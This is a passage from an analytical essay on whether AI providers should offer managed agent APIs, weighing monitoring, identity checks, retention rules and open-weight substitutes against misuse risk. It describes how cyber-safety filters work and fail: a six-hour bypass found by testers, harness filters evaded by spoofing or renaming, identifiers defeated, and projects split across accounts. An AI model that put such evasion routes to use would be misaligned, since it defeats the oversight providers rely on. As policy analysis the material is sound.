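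At those prices, network intrusion starts to resemble fraud, because an attacker no longer has to choose one target and study it. They can send agents against hundreds of companies and hope that a few are vulnerable. One person can start a single 15-hour run from a coding product and leave it unattended, without an API, but running 300 at once is much easier with one. The premise that API access makes misuse larger was weak for break-ins as long as skill was scarce, and it becomes stronger as the model supplies the skill.

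The calculation assumes that the attacker can get the model without its safeguards, and a higher price would do little to stop someone who could. A developer who pays for the ordinary API gets the same model with refusals, monitoring and the risk of losing the account. For intrusion, then, who may use the model's full cyber abilities matters more than whether they use a chat window or an API. The type of access matters more for fraud, because individual requests, such as for a polite email or a short summary of someone's career, often look harmless, and the number of them may be the only sign of fraud.

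## Monitoring, identity checks and enforcement by the provider

A provider can catch a fraudster by the number of polite emails he sends only if it can see the emails and knows that they come from one person. The fourth premise in the case for withholding access is that an API makes both harder.

### What the provider can observe

| Route | Request | Actions | Effects | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
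| Chat product | The user's own words | Every step in the provider's browser or sandbox | What shows up on the screen or in the files there | An account with a history |
| API to the model, developer's sandbox | What the developer's software sends | Only what the model asks for | Only what the software reports back | The developer, and an identifier if the developer supplies one |
| Managed agent API, provider's sandbox | What the developer's software sends | Every command, and every call to the developer's own tools | Results in the sandbox, and whatever the developer's tools report | The developer |
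| Managed agent API, developer's sandbox | What the developer's software sends | Every command the harness sends, and every call to the developer's own tools | Whatever the developer's machine and tools report | The developer |

When a developer has API access only to the model, the provider can see which actions the model requests but not what the developer's software does in response. If the model asks to copy a customer database, the provider can't tell whether the software ran the command, refused it, or ran it on a test database with invented names. The software could also send a false result back to the model.

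A managed agent API closes much of this gap, because every command starts in the harness on OpenAI's servers. Even when the agent works on the developer's laptop, the commands and their results pass through OpenAI. OpenAI still can't see what else is running on the laptop, or what the developer's own tools do after the harness calls them.

A provider can't see everything through either an API or its own chat product. If an agent in ChatGPT sends an email, OpenAI has the text but doesn't know whether the recipient then lost her savings. Given such blind spots in chat products, the claim that a provider sees less through an API is weak for actions in a managed agent API. The claim is stronger for the identity of the end user, who has an account with OpenAI when using ChatGPT but usually doesn't when using a developer's application.

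### How long the record lasts

Under zero data retention, the provider can see a request as it passes but can't review it later. OpenAI does not support zero data retention for the Agents API, even for a developer who runs the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and keeps an agent's session until the developer deletes it.

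The Responses API qualifies for zero data retention, but the Agents API does not. An approved customer who wants OpenAI to keep no prompts or replies therefore has to use the Responses API to call only the model and run the harness itself. This arrangement also gives OpenAI the least visibility into what happens. Consumer ChatGPT plans never had zero data retention either, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out.

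The resemblance does not hold for customers OpenAI has approved for Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps almost all of their content out of the abuse logs on every API. If such a customer used an agent, OpenAI would still store the session so that the work could continue, but its abuse logs would not contain the prompts and replies. The stored session would help in finding abuse only if a person or program were allowed to search it for that purpose.

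### From a topic filter to a closed account

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company monitors for computer crime. OpenAI first trains the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as stealing passwords. A separate system then checks the conversation in three steps.

1. A small, fast classifier decides whether the content has anything to do with cybersecurity. Most traffic doesn't, and goes no further.
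2. A second model reasons about the content that remains. It decides where the response belongs in a list of cyber threats, and blocks the response if the list marks that kind as high risk.
3. If an account reaches set risk thresholds, OpenAI may review it as a whole, first by software and in some cases by a person.

The first step saves money, since running a reasoning model on every recipe and cover letter would cost far too much. It also limits what the second step can achieve, because the second model receives only what the classifier flags. The share of dangerous content stopped is therefore the product of the two steps' rates. To take invented figures, if the classifier flagged 98% of dangerous content and the second model blocked 95% of what it received, together they would stop 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%.

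The second step applies different limits to different users. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added a block on using agents for large-scale searches for software flaws and on linking several flaws into one attack, and lifted it only for users in its trusted-access programme. A verified security team may therefore be able to make a request that is blocked for an unverified user.

In the third step, reviewers consider how much harm the user could do with the account and what the user seems to intend. OpenAI can respond by watching the account more closely, blocking more of its requests, inviting the user to apply for trusted access, or closing the account. Intent is easier to judge from a month of requests than from one, so a lack of records hinders this step more than the others.

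OpenAI has also changed how it handles flagged requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that with GPT-5.3-Codex, the system sent high-risk traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2 instead of blocking it. A programmer flagged by mistake still got an answer, though a worse one. Blocking is worse for that programmer, but it does more to stop a criminal for whom GPT-5.2 is good enough.

OpenAI makes separate arrangements with API customers who do a lot of security work. Some customers let OpenAI preserve content that its classifiers flag as a severe risk, so that its staff can investigate. Others share information about threats they have seen. This sharing relies on the developer to notice abuse, which is reasonable to expect of a large security firm but much less so of a new two-person startup.

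### Suspensions and safety identifiers

By November 2026, OpenAI had written separate rules for API models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that when suspicious activity passes an unspecified threshold, the company temporarily withdraws access to the model, and the developer's software receives an error with the code `cyber_policy`. The suspension appears to last seven days, since OpenAI tells customers who need access back sooner to contact support.

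Customers with zero data retention face the same suspensions and an additional check, in which OpenAI can stop a single request even after the reply has begun to arrive. This makes sense because OpenAI can't read the conversation later, but an agent may stop halfway through a job as a result.

If the developer supplies a safety identifier for each person, OpenAI may suspend only the person concerned, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation.

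#### One abuser among 50,000 users

Suppose a writing app has 50,000 users who each send ten requests a day, and one of them starts sending 200 requests a day for help with break-ins. Without user identifiers, OpenAI sees about 500,000 daily requests from a single customer, of which 200, or 0.04%, are suspicious. It cannot tell whether one criminal sent them or 200 curious students did.

- Without identifiers, a seven-day suspension costs the other 49,999 users 49,999 × 7 = 349,993 days of service between them.
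- With identifiers, OpenAI can see that all 200 requests come from one user, and a suspension costs the others nothing.

Identifiers matter even more when the provider flags a user by mistake. Suppose OpenAI's monitoring mistakes one honest user in 100,000 for an abuser each month, and one such user is enough to reach the threshold. An app with 50,000 users would then have a false alarm every two months on average. If each block lasted a week, the whole app could be offline for six weeks a year without identifiers, while with them about six users a year would each lose access for a week.

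These numbers give a developer a strong reason to send identifiers, but OpenAI's *Safety checks* only recommends them and doesn't require them. Its list of APIs that accept the field includes the Responses API and the Images API but not the Agents API. The software firm that serves 300 bakeries may therefore have no standard way to tell OpenAI which baker a session belongs to, and one dishonest baker could put the other 299 at risk of suspension. This omission is the strongest support for the premise in the documentation, and one of the easiest things to fix.

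#### What an identifier can't do

An identifier shows that two requests come from the same person without showing who the person is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks developers to scramble usernames or email addresses before sending them, so OpenAI receives a meaningless string. If the police want a name, the developer has to supply it. OpenAI suggests that developers require people to log in, and mentions credit cards and identity cards as stronger checks, but lets developers choose.

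A blocked user can also return under another email address and get a new identifier. OpenAI tells developers to prevent this. A dishonest developer could instead issue a new identifier for every request. The provider could then act only against the developer's own account.

Mistaken blocks are also hard to undo. In its general safety checks, which began with GPT-5 and deal mainly with biological and chemical risks, OpenAI can block an identifier completely but currently cannot unblock it. A developer could give a wrongly blocked customer a new identifier, but doing the same for a rightly blocked customer would defeat the block. The checks are more lenient towards organisations. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high-risk thresholds first gets errors and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue, usually for another seven days.

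Other providers have similar fields. Vercel passes developers' requests on to many different models, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that it sends the same identifier to OpenAI and Meta as `safety_identifier` and to Anthropic as `metadata.user_id`. If one model is unavailable and another takes over, the identifier goes with the request. Three providers could therefore hold the same code for the same person, but this helps against abuse only if they share information with each other.

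### Grades of access

Monitoring catches people after they have begun. A provider can also ask who they are beforehand, and give more to those who prove more.

The idea predates the current schemes. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argued that AI developers should let people use a system without giving up control of it, so that the public gets the safe uses but not the dangerous ones. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that companies renting out very large amounts of computing power should check their customers' identities, much as banks do. Both treat access as a matter of degree rather than a choice between an open API and none.

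*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes identifiers for running AI systems, such as one session of an agent, that let the people who deal with a system find out about it or reach someone responsible. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) adds credentials that show which person an agent is acting for and what that person has allowed. OpenAI can use a safety identifier to recognize the same baker from one week to the next, but the wholesaler whose website the baker's agent visits gets no information from it.

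OpenAI's present grades run from a payment record to a physical key.

| Grade | What OpenAI checks | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Usage tier | Money spent | Higher limits, and sometimes an early preview |
| Organisation verification | An identity document | Certain advanced models and functions |
| Daybreak Blue | Identity, purpose and account security | Fewer refusals of security work on models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol |
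| Daybreak Red | An approved organisation, with stronger verification | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Red access, a separate review and a list of permitted network addresses | GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI introduced organisation verification for the API in April 2025. A consultant quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) compared it to the "know your customer" rules that cryptocurrency businesses follow against money laundering. It shares a weakness with those rules, which launderers get round with borrowed identities. An identity document helps a provider find someone after the harm and discourages people with something to lose, but the provider can't tell from it what they intend to do.

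#### Trusted Access for Cyber

Under trusted access, a provider checks a user's purpose as well as their identity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a pilot in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* that the program had Blue and Red tiers by 11 August. Individuals cannot apply for Red. To get Blue, they must now be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and own a hardware security key, a small device that proves a login is theirs. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements.

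An approval covers a particular person or service, in a particular workspace or API project, for a particular model and product surface, such as the API or Codex. If a bank got Blue approval for GPT-6 Sol in its security team's API project, the team couldn't use that approval in the bank's customer chatbot, in a colleague's project or to get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra. Approved users also have to switch the permission on. For the newest models, API requests that don't include the permission get the standard refusals.

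Such narrow approvals limit what a thief can gain, because an ordinary stolen API key doesn't give trusted access. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from network addresses on the customer's list, so a thief can't simply use a copied key from their own computer.

Members of the scheme may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Security firms that want to do so can use the separate partner programme described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. The restriction is consistent with the scheme's checks, which cover a bank's security team, for example, but not the bank's customers.

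These grades also apply to the Agents API, where a developer selects the programme for each session. The provider can therefore sell managed agents widely while limiting the most dangerous abilities to a few developers, which weakens the argument for denying everyone access.

### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Anthropic applies its strictest retention rule to six models, which *Covered Models* lists, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic or the cloud company keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days. The same terms apply in Anthropic's own apps, in its API and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Only approved partners can use the Mythos models, while any commercial customer can use Fable.

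OpenAI's retention rule depends more on the form of access, since a customer can have zero data retention with the Responses API but not with the Agents API. An advantage of Anthropic's approach is that a criminal who wants the strongest model can't avoid the retention rule by accessing it another way. A disadvantage is that a hospital using Fable to summarise letters falls under the same rule as a stranger using it to probe networks.

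Anthropic predicted in a risk report that its data retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Anthropic has since made an exception that lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications until a replacement is ready.

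Google's 2025 developer rules provided for keeping prompts and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days to look for abuse, the longest default period of the three. When Claude models are sold through Google's cloud, retained data stays there, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, so Google and Anthropic share the task of monitoring the customer.

### The privacy objection

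Thirty days of logs from an autonomous agent can reveal far more than thirty days of chat. An agent at a law firm reads whole case files, and one at a hospital reads patients' records. The provider's servers then hold another copy that a hacker could steal or a court could demand, and the patients never agreed to this. Some organisations can't accept this under any terms. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses explain that letting a new company hold their data requires new contracts and notices to all their customers, and that only their own staff may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents.

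Anthropic first responded by restricting access to the retained conversations. By default, none of its employees can read them. When its software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it. These restrictions address the risk of curious employees reading the records, but they don't solve the hospital's problem, because the records have still left the hospital.

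The second approach leaves the logs with the customer. Anthropic and OpenAI announced versions of it within weeks of each other in 2026. In Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's software searches them for patterns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents Private Safety Processing, which works in much the same way.

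Anthropic sends warnings of a problem to the customer, whose own staff investigate. OpenAI sends the customer the full alert and also receives a short signal itself, which gives the type and severity of the activity but none of the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes the signal as "narrowly defined".

Anthropic's arrangement works well if an outsider has stolen the customer's key, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. An abusive customer, however, would just learn that someone had noticed. Anthropic partly protects against this by requiring customers to request access and by having designed the system with more than 100 established companies, including large US banks. OpenAI's signal lets it act against a dishonest customer, but OpenAI can't check the verdict it acts on. A customer who thinks the verdict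 is wrong can choose to show OpenAI the conversation.

OpenAI does not yet offer this compromise for managed agents. Its documentation lists the Agents API as ineligible for both zero data retention and the version of Private Safety Processing in which OpenAI stores encrypted logs. A strict privacy rule can therefore lead a hospital to run its own harness, which is the option with the least oversight.

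### Divided projects and determined testers

People can split a harmful project into parts that each look harmless and spread them across several accounts or providers. Anthropic and OpenAI both give this as a reason for examining many requests together. This helps when the accounts are all at one company, especially if they share a payment card or network address. It does little when the project is spread across companies, because OpenAI can't search Anthropic's logs.

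Users' ability to divide a project into separate parts seriously limits monitoring, but it is a poor argument for withholding an API in particular, because they can also divide a project between two chat windows. The difference is one of scale, since an API makes it easier to produce and recombine many parts. Identifiers and identity checks address part of the problem by making extra accounts harder to get.

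Expert testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't confirm that the changes worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error. The final version blocked every serious bypass that other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified. This is good evidence that the final version stops those bypasses, but weaker evidence that it would stop new ones.

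Six hours is a useful measure of what the blocks achieve. They will stop someone who gives up after an afternoon, but they will only delay a skilled group. Against that group, the provider relies on account reviews, since the activity of an attacker who has got past the filter can still be traced if the provider has kept records.

### The cost to legitimate security work

Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers and often word their requests the same way. OpenAI gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to repair a system or from someone who has stolen the code. Any filter strict enough to stop the thief will sometimes stop the programmer too.

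OpenAI asked a group of security advisers where its filters might do this kind of damage. The advisers recommended keeping much of the work open to everyone when it concerns a person's own systems, open-source software or a laboratory, and when the result is defensive, such as a test that a repair works. They also identified work that certain defenders need but that is too sensitive for general release.

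Trusted access is OpenAI's response to the second group. In early 2026 the company hoped very few users would have to join and planned to judge individual requests rather than whole accounts in most cases, but the programme has since grown. Its current rules serve established security departments well and independent researchers less well. Someone working alone can't apply for Red, and so normally can't get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, however good their record. Approval also depends partly on how much OpenAI thinks an applicant can strengthen security more widely, which probably favours organisations it has heard of.

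Approved members still have some requests refused. That may be right for a model with Astra's abilities, but it means identity checks reduce the harm from false alarms without eliminating it. An appeal process helps with the remaining false alarms. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* invites users to contest a decision and add information, though an appeal takes time that an organisation under attack may not have.

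### Who is responsible

The newest laws put duties on the company that develops the model. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). For the most capable models, the framework covers what OpenAI calls systemic risks, including catastrophes. Smaller harms, such as an agent cheating one person out of $2,000, fall under other laws, chiefly those on fraud.

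Usage terms pass some of the monitoring and enforcement to the developer. A customer who obtains zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring must ensure that its users follow OpenAI's policies and carry out any moderation and reporting required by law. This is fair because the customer has asked OpenAI to monitor it less closely. The arrangement is only as effective as the customer's ability to do this work, so OpenAI makes it subject to approval.

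End users are responsible for what they do on purpose. OpenAI's policies forbid malicious hacking in every product, and breaking into a network is a crime whether the user does it through a chat window or an API. Responsibility is much less clear when nobody meant any harm, for example if an agent orders the wrong flour for a baker. Who pays for the mistake will depend largely on the contracts between the baker, the software firm and OpenAI.

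## What withholding access prevents when substitutes exist

A fraudster who can't start one company's agent through an API may give up or use something else. Marginal risk is the harm that API access adds beyond what people could do without it. The fifth premise in the case for withholding access is that misusers lack a comparable substitute, which would make the marginal risk large.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 fraudsters would each use a managed agent API to steal $20,000 a month. If the provider keeps the API closed, 30 give up and the other 70 turn to a substitute that works three-quarters as well.

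- Harm with access: 100 × $20,000 = $2,000,000 a month
- Harm without access: 70 × $15,000 = $1,050,000 a month
- Marginal risk: $950,000 a month

By withholding access, the provider prevents less than half of the harm that people would do with its API. Of the $950,000 in prevented harm, $600,000 comes from fraudsters who give up and $350,000 from the substitute's poorer quality. The $600,000 shrinks as substitutes become easier to set up, and the $350,000 lasts only until the substitute catches up.

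### A copy of deep research in 24 hours

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and software, gave itself 24 hours to build a copy that could browse the web, read files and run calculations. The copy was available to developers by 5 February, according to *My Notes on Open Deep Researcher* (2025).

The team compared the two agents on GAIA, a public benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer. One task requires an agent to identify the fruit in a painting, work out which ocean liner appeared in a film and find that ship's breakfast menu from 1949. The copy scored 55.15% and OpenAI's original 67%, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities*. Anyone could have an agent with about 82% of the original's score within three days, while developers waited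 more than four months for OpenAI to give them access to the original.

The Decoder reports that the copy relies on open-source language models, but Hugging Face's announcement names OpenAI's o1 as the model behind the 55% result. While OpenAI was withholding its agent, another of its models could power a fairly good imitation.

Much of the copy's ability came from the harness. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* reports that a simple agent library raised leading models' scores on the GAIA benchmark by up to 60 points. The last 12 points were harder to gain because OpenAI had trained its model specifically for web tasks, which a harness can't do. Hugging Face expected a full reproduction to take time, and its agent still had trouble operating a browser. GAIA rewards short, checkable answers, so it doesn't show which agent writes better long reports.

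Alibaba later released Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source model built for this work. McConnon reports in *Deep research on a dime* that its developers consider it faster and cheaper than other agents capable of complex research. But substitutes don't always arrive so quickly. Google had launched a deep research feature in December 2024, and nobody seriously tried to copy it until OpenAI's version drew attention to the idea.

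### Building an agent from parts

A developer without a managed agent API can still buy access to a model and supply their own harness. The tokens needn't cost more, since OpenAI adds no fee for running the harness in its Agents API. *Anthropic*, a setup guide for the popular open-source harness OpenClaw, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. An agent that read 10 million tokens and wrote 200,000 would cost $44, before any discount for text the model has already processed. The same job would cost $1.10 with the smaller Haiku 5.5, if each prompt stayed below 100,000 tokens.

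Developers who run their own harness mostly have to put in extra labour, and the loss of quality is hard to measure. Ciridae, the customer that praised the Agents API at its launch, had already reached about 84% of its API score with its earlier setup. It also told OpenAI that its agents had become four times faster. Other developers may lose less by running their own harness, since OpenAI probably picked a customer with a large gain.

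If OpenAI closed the Agents API, a fraudster could still download the published Codex harness behind it and connect it to a model instead of writing his own harness. He would lose the updates that come with each new model and the servers that keep an agent running for days, though several companies rent out sandboxes that he could use in place of the servers.

Open-source harnesses also let people change models. OpenClaw works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and developers had made 47,700 copies of its code by 2 March 2026, less than four months after its release. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes developers connecting Anthropic's own harness to cheaper models from rival companies. Withholding only the harness therefore prevents very little. The model is harder to replace, and anyone who tries to misuse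 it through an ordinary API still faces its refusals and the provider's monitoring.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are not subject to that monitoring. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without an account.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the number of days between the public release of each major open-weight model and that of the first closed model with at least the same score on an index of general ability.

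| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka can count only closed models that the public could use, so the lag behind the laboratories' unreleased models is longer.

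Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to the capabilities a misuser would get.

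The gap between open-weight and closed models matters most on long tasks. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete. The task length that closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. When the best closed model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, an open-weight model does so on tasks of about seven hours, which is longer than most frauds need an agent to work without help.

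Price would not stop most misusers from switching to an open-weight model. Mozilla found that the best one scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. Running such a model privately is harder. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people would have to rent the model from a hosting company, which could choose to monitor them.

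#### Open-weight models and hacking

A model can be further behind in hacking than its general scores suggest. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the US models reached step 28.5, according to Forkast.

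Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that the model also helped with offensive work without objecting. A weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that usually refuses.

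UK AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of a Claude model released five months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. With a lag of five to ten months, an open-weight model would match the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, between February and July 2027. UK AISI warns against extrapolating this way, because open-weight developers may not be able to repeat the recent jumps in the strongest closed models.

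Some developers of substitute models may choose to limit what their models can do. Before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and from the practice environments used in its later training. This cut the model's score on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

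Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing open weights that would raise the ceiling of cyber capability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). This is a lenient marginal-risk standard, because an open-weight model below the ceiling can still add a good deal to what most people can do. GPT-6 Astra sets a high ceiling, but most people can't reach it because OpenAI trained it to refuse and checks who may use its full abilities. Moonshot can't recall weights once it has published them, and anyone who downloads them can try to train the missing skills back in.

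### Agents on a chat subscription

The fourth substitute is the hosted product itself, which people can automate with an ordinary subscription. The model is the same, so users lose no quality and don't have to wait for a copy. It can also be much cheaper than an API. In 2026 this led to a long dispute, mainly between Anthropic and the users of outside harnesses.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let people use a Claude subscription with its own harness by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, the company's official product. Anthropic blocked this in January. It argued that outside harnesses caused faults that it couldn't diagnose and that users blamed on the model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. Its filters also banned some accounts by mistake. Users suspected that the real reason was money,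 since a $200 subscription could easily cover more than $1,000 of API use in a month.

Google restricted OpenClaw users in February. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users* reports that Varun Mohan, a Google engineer, blamed "malicious usage" of Antigravity. But the harm he described was slower service for other customers.

On 4 April Anthropic barred OpenClaw from its subscriptions and told users to pay for the extra usage or supply an API key. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave limited capacity as the reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices. According to the article, heavy users had been paying less than a fifth of the API price, and some said their costs would rise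 as much as fiftyfold.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features before locking out open source. People soon found that OpenClaw could send its requests through a copy of Claude Code already signed in on the same machine. Anthropic tried to detect this too, but Steinberger, posting as steipete, said a few name changes were enough to get past the filter. OpenAI opened ChatGPT subscriptions to OpenClaw, according to The Next Web.

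In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers could use outside harnesses again from 15 June, but with a separate monthly allowance (Axios, *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, 2026). The allowance ranged from $20 to $200 depending on the plan, according to Zed, which makes a code editor. The announcement angered many users, and on 15 June Anthropic paused the change, so outside applications continued to draw on the normal subscription limits.

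The rules were less clear in practice. In July, the blog post Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) described a warning that using an outside harness would incur separate per-token charges. Anthropic added API credits to some plans in October, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, developers still may not collect users' Claude logins or route requests through users' subscriptions. Users may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, and OpenClaw now starts that copy and lets it handle the login.

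The dispute was about cost and reliability, so it is only indirect evidence about misuse. It shows that a provider can make unofficial automation expensive and unreliable, which will deter some people, but also that determined users soon find a way around a block or a rival willing to serve them. A criminal who does either is at a disadvantage compared with one using open weights, because the provider still sees the requests and can close the account, though the account may be stolen.

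### Whether closure moves misuse out of sight

One objection to withholding access is that it drives misusers to places where the provider can't watch them.

| Where a refused user goes | What the first provider still sees | Who else can watch |
|---|---|---|
| Own harness on the same provider's model API | Requests and replies, but not what the user's machine does | The company hosting the sandbox, if there is one |
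| A rival's API | Nothing | The rival |
| Open weights on a rented server | Nothing | The hosting company |
| Open weights on the user's own machines | Nothing | Nobody |
| Unofficial automation of the chat product | Everything it sees of other subscribers | Nobody |

Whether this makes closure harmful depends on how much fraud the provider would have prevented by monitoring an open API. Suppose it would have caught half of the 100 fraudsters before they took any money. The other 50 would then take 50 × $20,000 = $1,000,000 a month. If the API is closed, the 70 who turn to a substitute take $1,050,000 a month, so closure does slightly more harm than good.

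However, this assumes that the fraudsters the provider catches don't try again elsewhere. If the provider only closes their accounts, those 50 face the same choice as people who never had access. Fifteen give up, and 35 move to the substitute and take $15,000 each, which adds $525,000 in harm. The total with an open API rises to $1,525,000, well above the total with a closed one.

So closing accounts isn't enough to make an open API the safer choice in this example. The provider would also have to warn victims, help the police identify the fraudster, or learn how to stop others from using the same method. Anthropic's reports on the operations it has disrupted serve the last purpose. A provider that bans accounts and publishes nothing benefits much less from being able to monitor how people use its API.

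The opposing argument is that even a small obstacle deters casual misusers. People do abandon things that take an afternoon to set up, but anyone planning to use an API can probably already write a script, and downloading an agent harness is little extra work for them. Casual misusers are more likely to use an agent API through someone else's product, such as an app that promises to find out everything about a former partner. If the API is closed, fewer people will build such an app, and most of its customers wouldn't build one themselves.

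Delay can also give defenders time, if they use it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users hadn't yet received them. Even if a large AI company withheld its agent API for a year, that gap would remain unless Firefox's developers delivered their fixes faster.

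### Fraud, break-ins and honest mistakes

For spam, mass persuasion and routine fraud, the substitutes are already good enough. These schemes need many adequate messages, and an open-weight model can write them as well as a closed one. Withholding an agent API may stop some beginners and the apps that would have served them. It will do little to stop organised groups, and it may do harm if the provider would have shared what it learned about them.

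The case for delay is much stronger for break-ins at well-defended organisations. A lag of five to ten months matters when the strongest models can attack networks that weaker ones can't, and defenders can spend that time repairing flaws. But a provider gains this time by limiting who can use the model's hacking abilities. If it withholds the managed agent but still sells the same abilities through an ordinary model API, attackers can add the Codex harness themselves.

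One company also can't secure the whole delay by itself. If Anthropic withholds an ability that OpenAI sells, attackers only need to open an OpenAI account. To delay access to the most dangerous abilities, all the leading developers would have to withhold them, and the delay would still end when an open-weight model caught up.

Withholding access backfires most clearly with accidents, because honest developers rarely give up a product over a missing API. The software firm with 300 bakeries would connect an open-source harness to an ordinary model, run it on its own servers, and have to rebuild safeguards that a managed service could have supplied. Since the firm never meant any harm, withholding the managed API prevents no misuse and makes a serious mistake more likely.

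## What developers, researchers and defenders gain from access

A software firm that falls back on an open-source harness also loses the time its programmers spend maintaining the harness. The sixth premise in the case for withholding access is that a closed API prevents enough harm to outweigh such losses. These losses are easy to overlook because they include products that developers never built, which nobody can count the way a provider can count the accounts it bans.

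### What developers want from an API

In the OpenAI forum thread *Plans for Deep Research tools and the API*, developers explained what the ChatGPT version couldn't do for them. One wanted to search subscription data in-house, without giving OpenAI access. Another wanted the agent to log in to Bloomberg, read transcripts of earnings calls and combine them with official filings. A third asked whether OpenAI's terms allowed anyone to automate the chat product. These developers were a handful of enthusiasts, and one person replied that Operator could already do most of this.

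With an API, the first developer could write a tool that searches the data on the company's own servers and passes on only the matching passages. OpenAI would still receive those passages, since the model has to read them, but it wouldn't have a login to the whole collection. The firm that serves 300 bakeries could give its agent a tool for reading quotes but none for changing a baker's bank details. It could also keep its own log of every quote and order, so that if a baker disputed an order from March, it could look up what the agent had seen. In ChatGPT, those records would be spread across 300 separate accounts.

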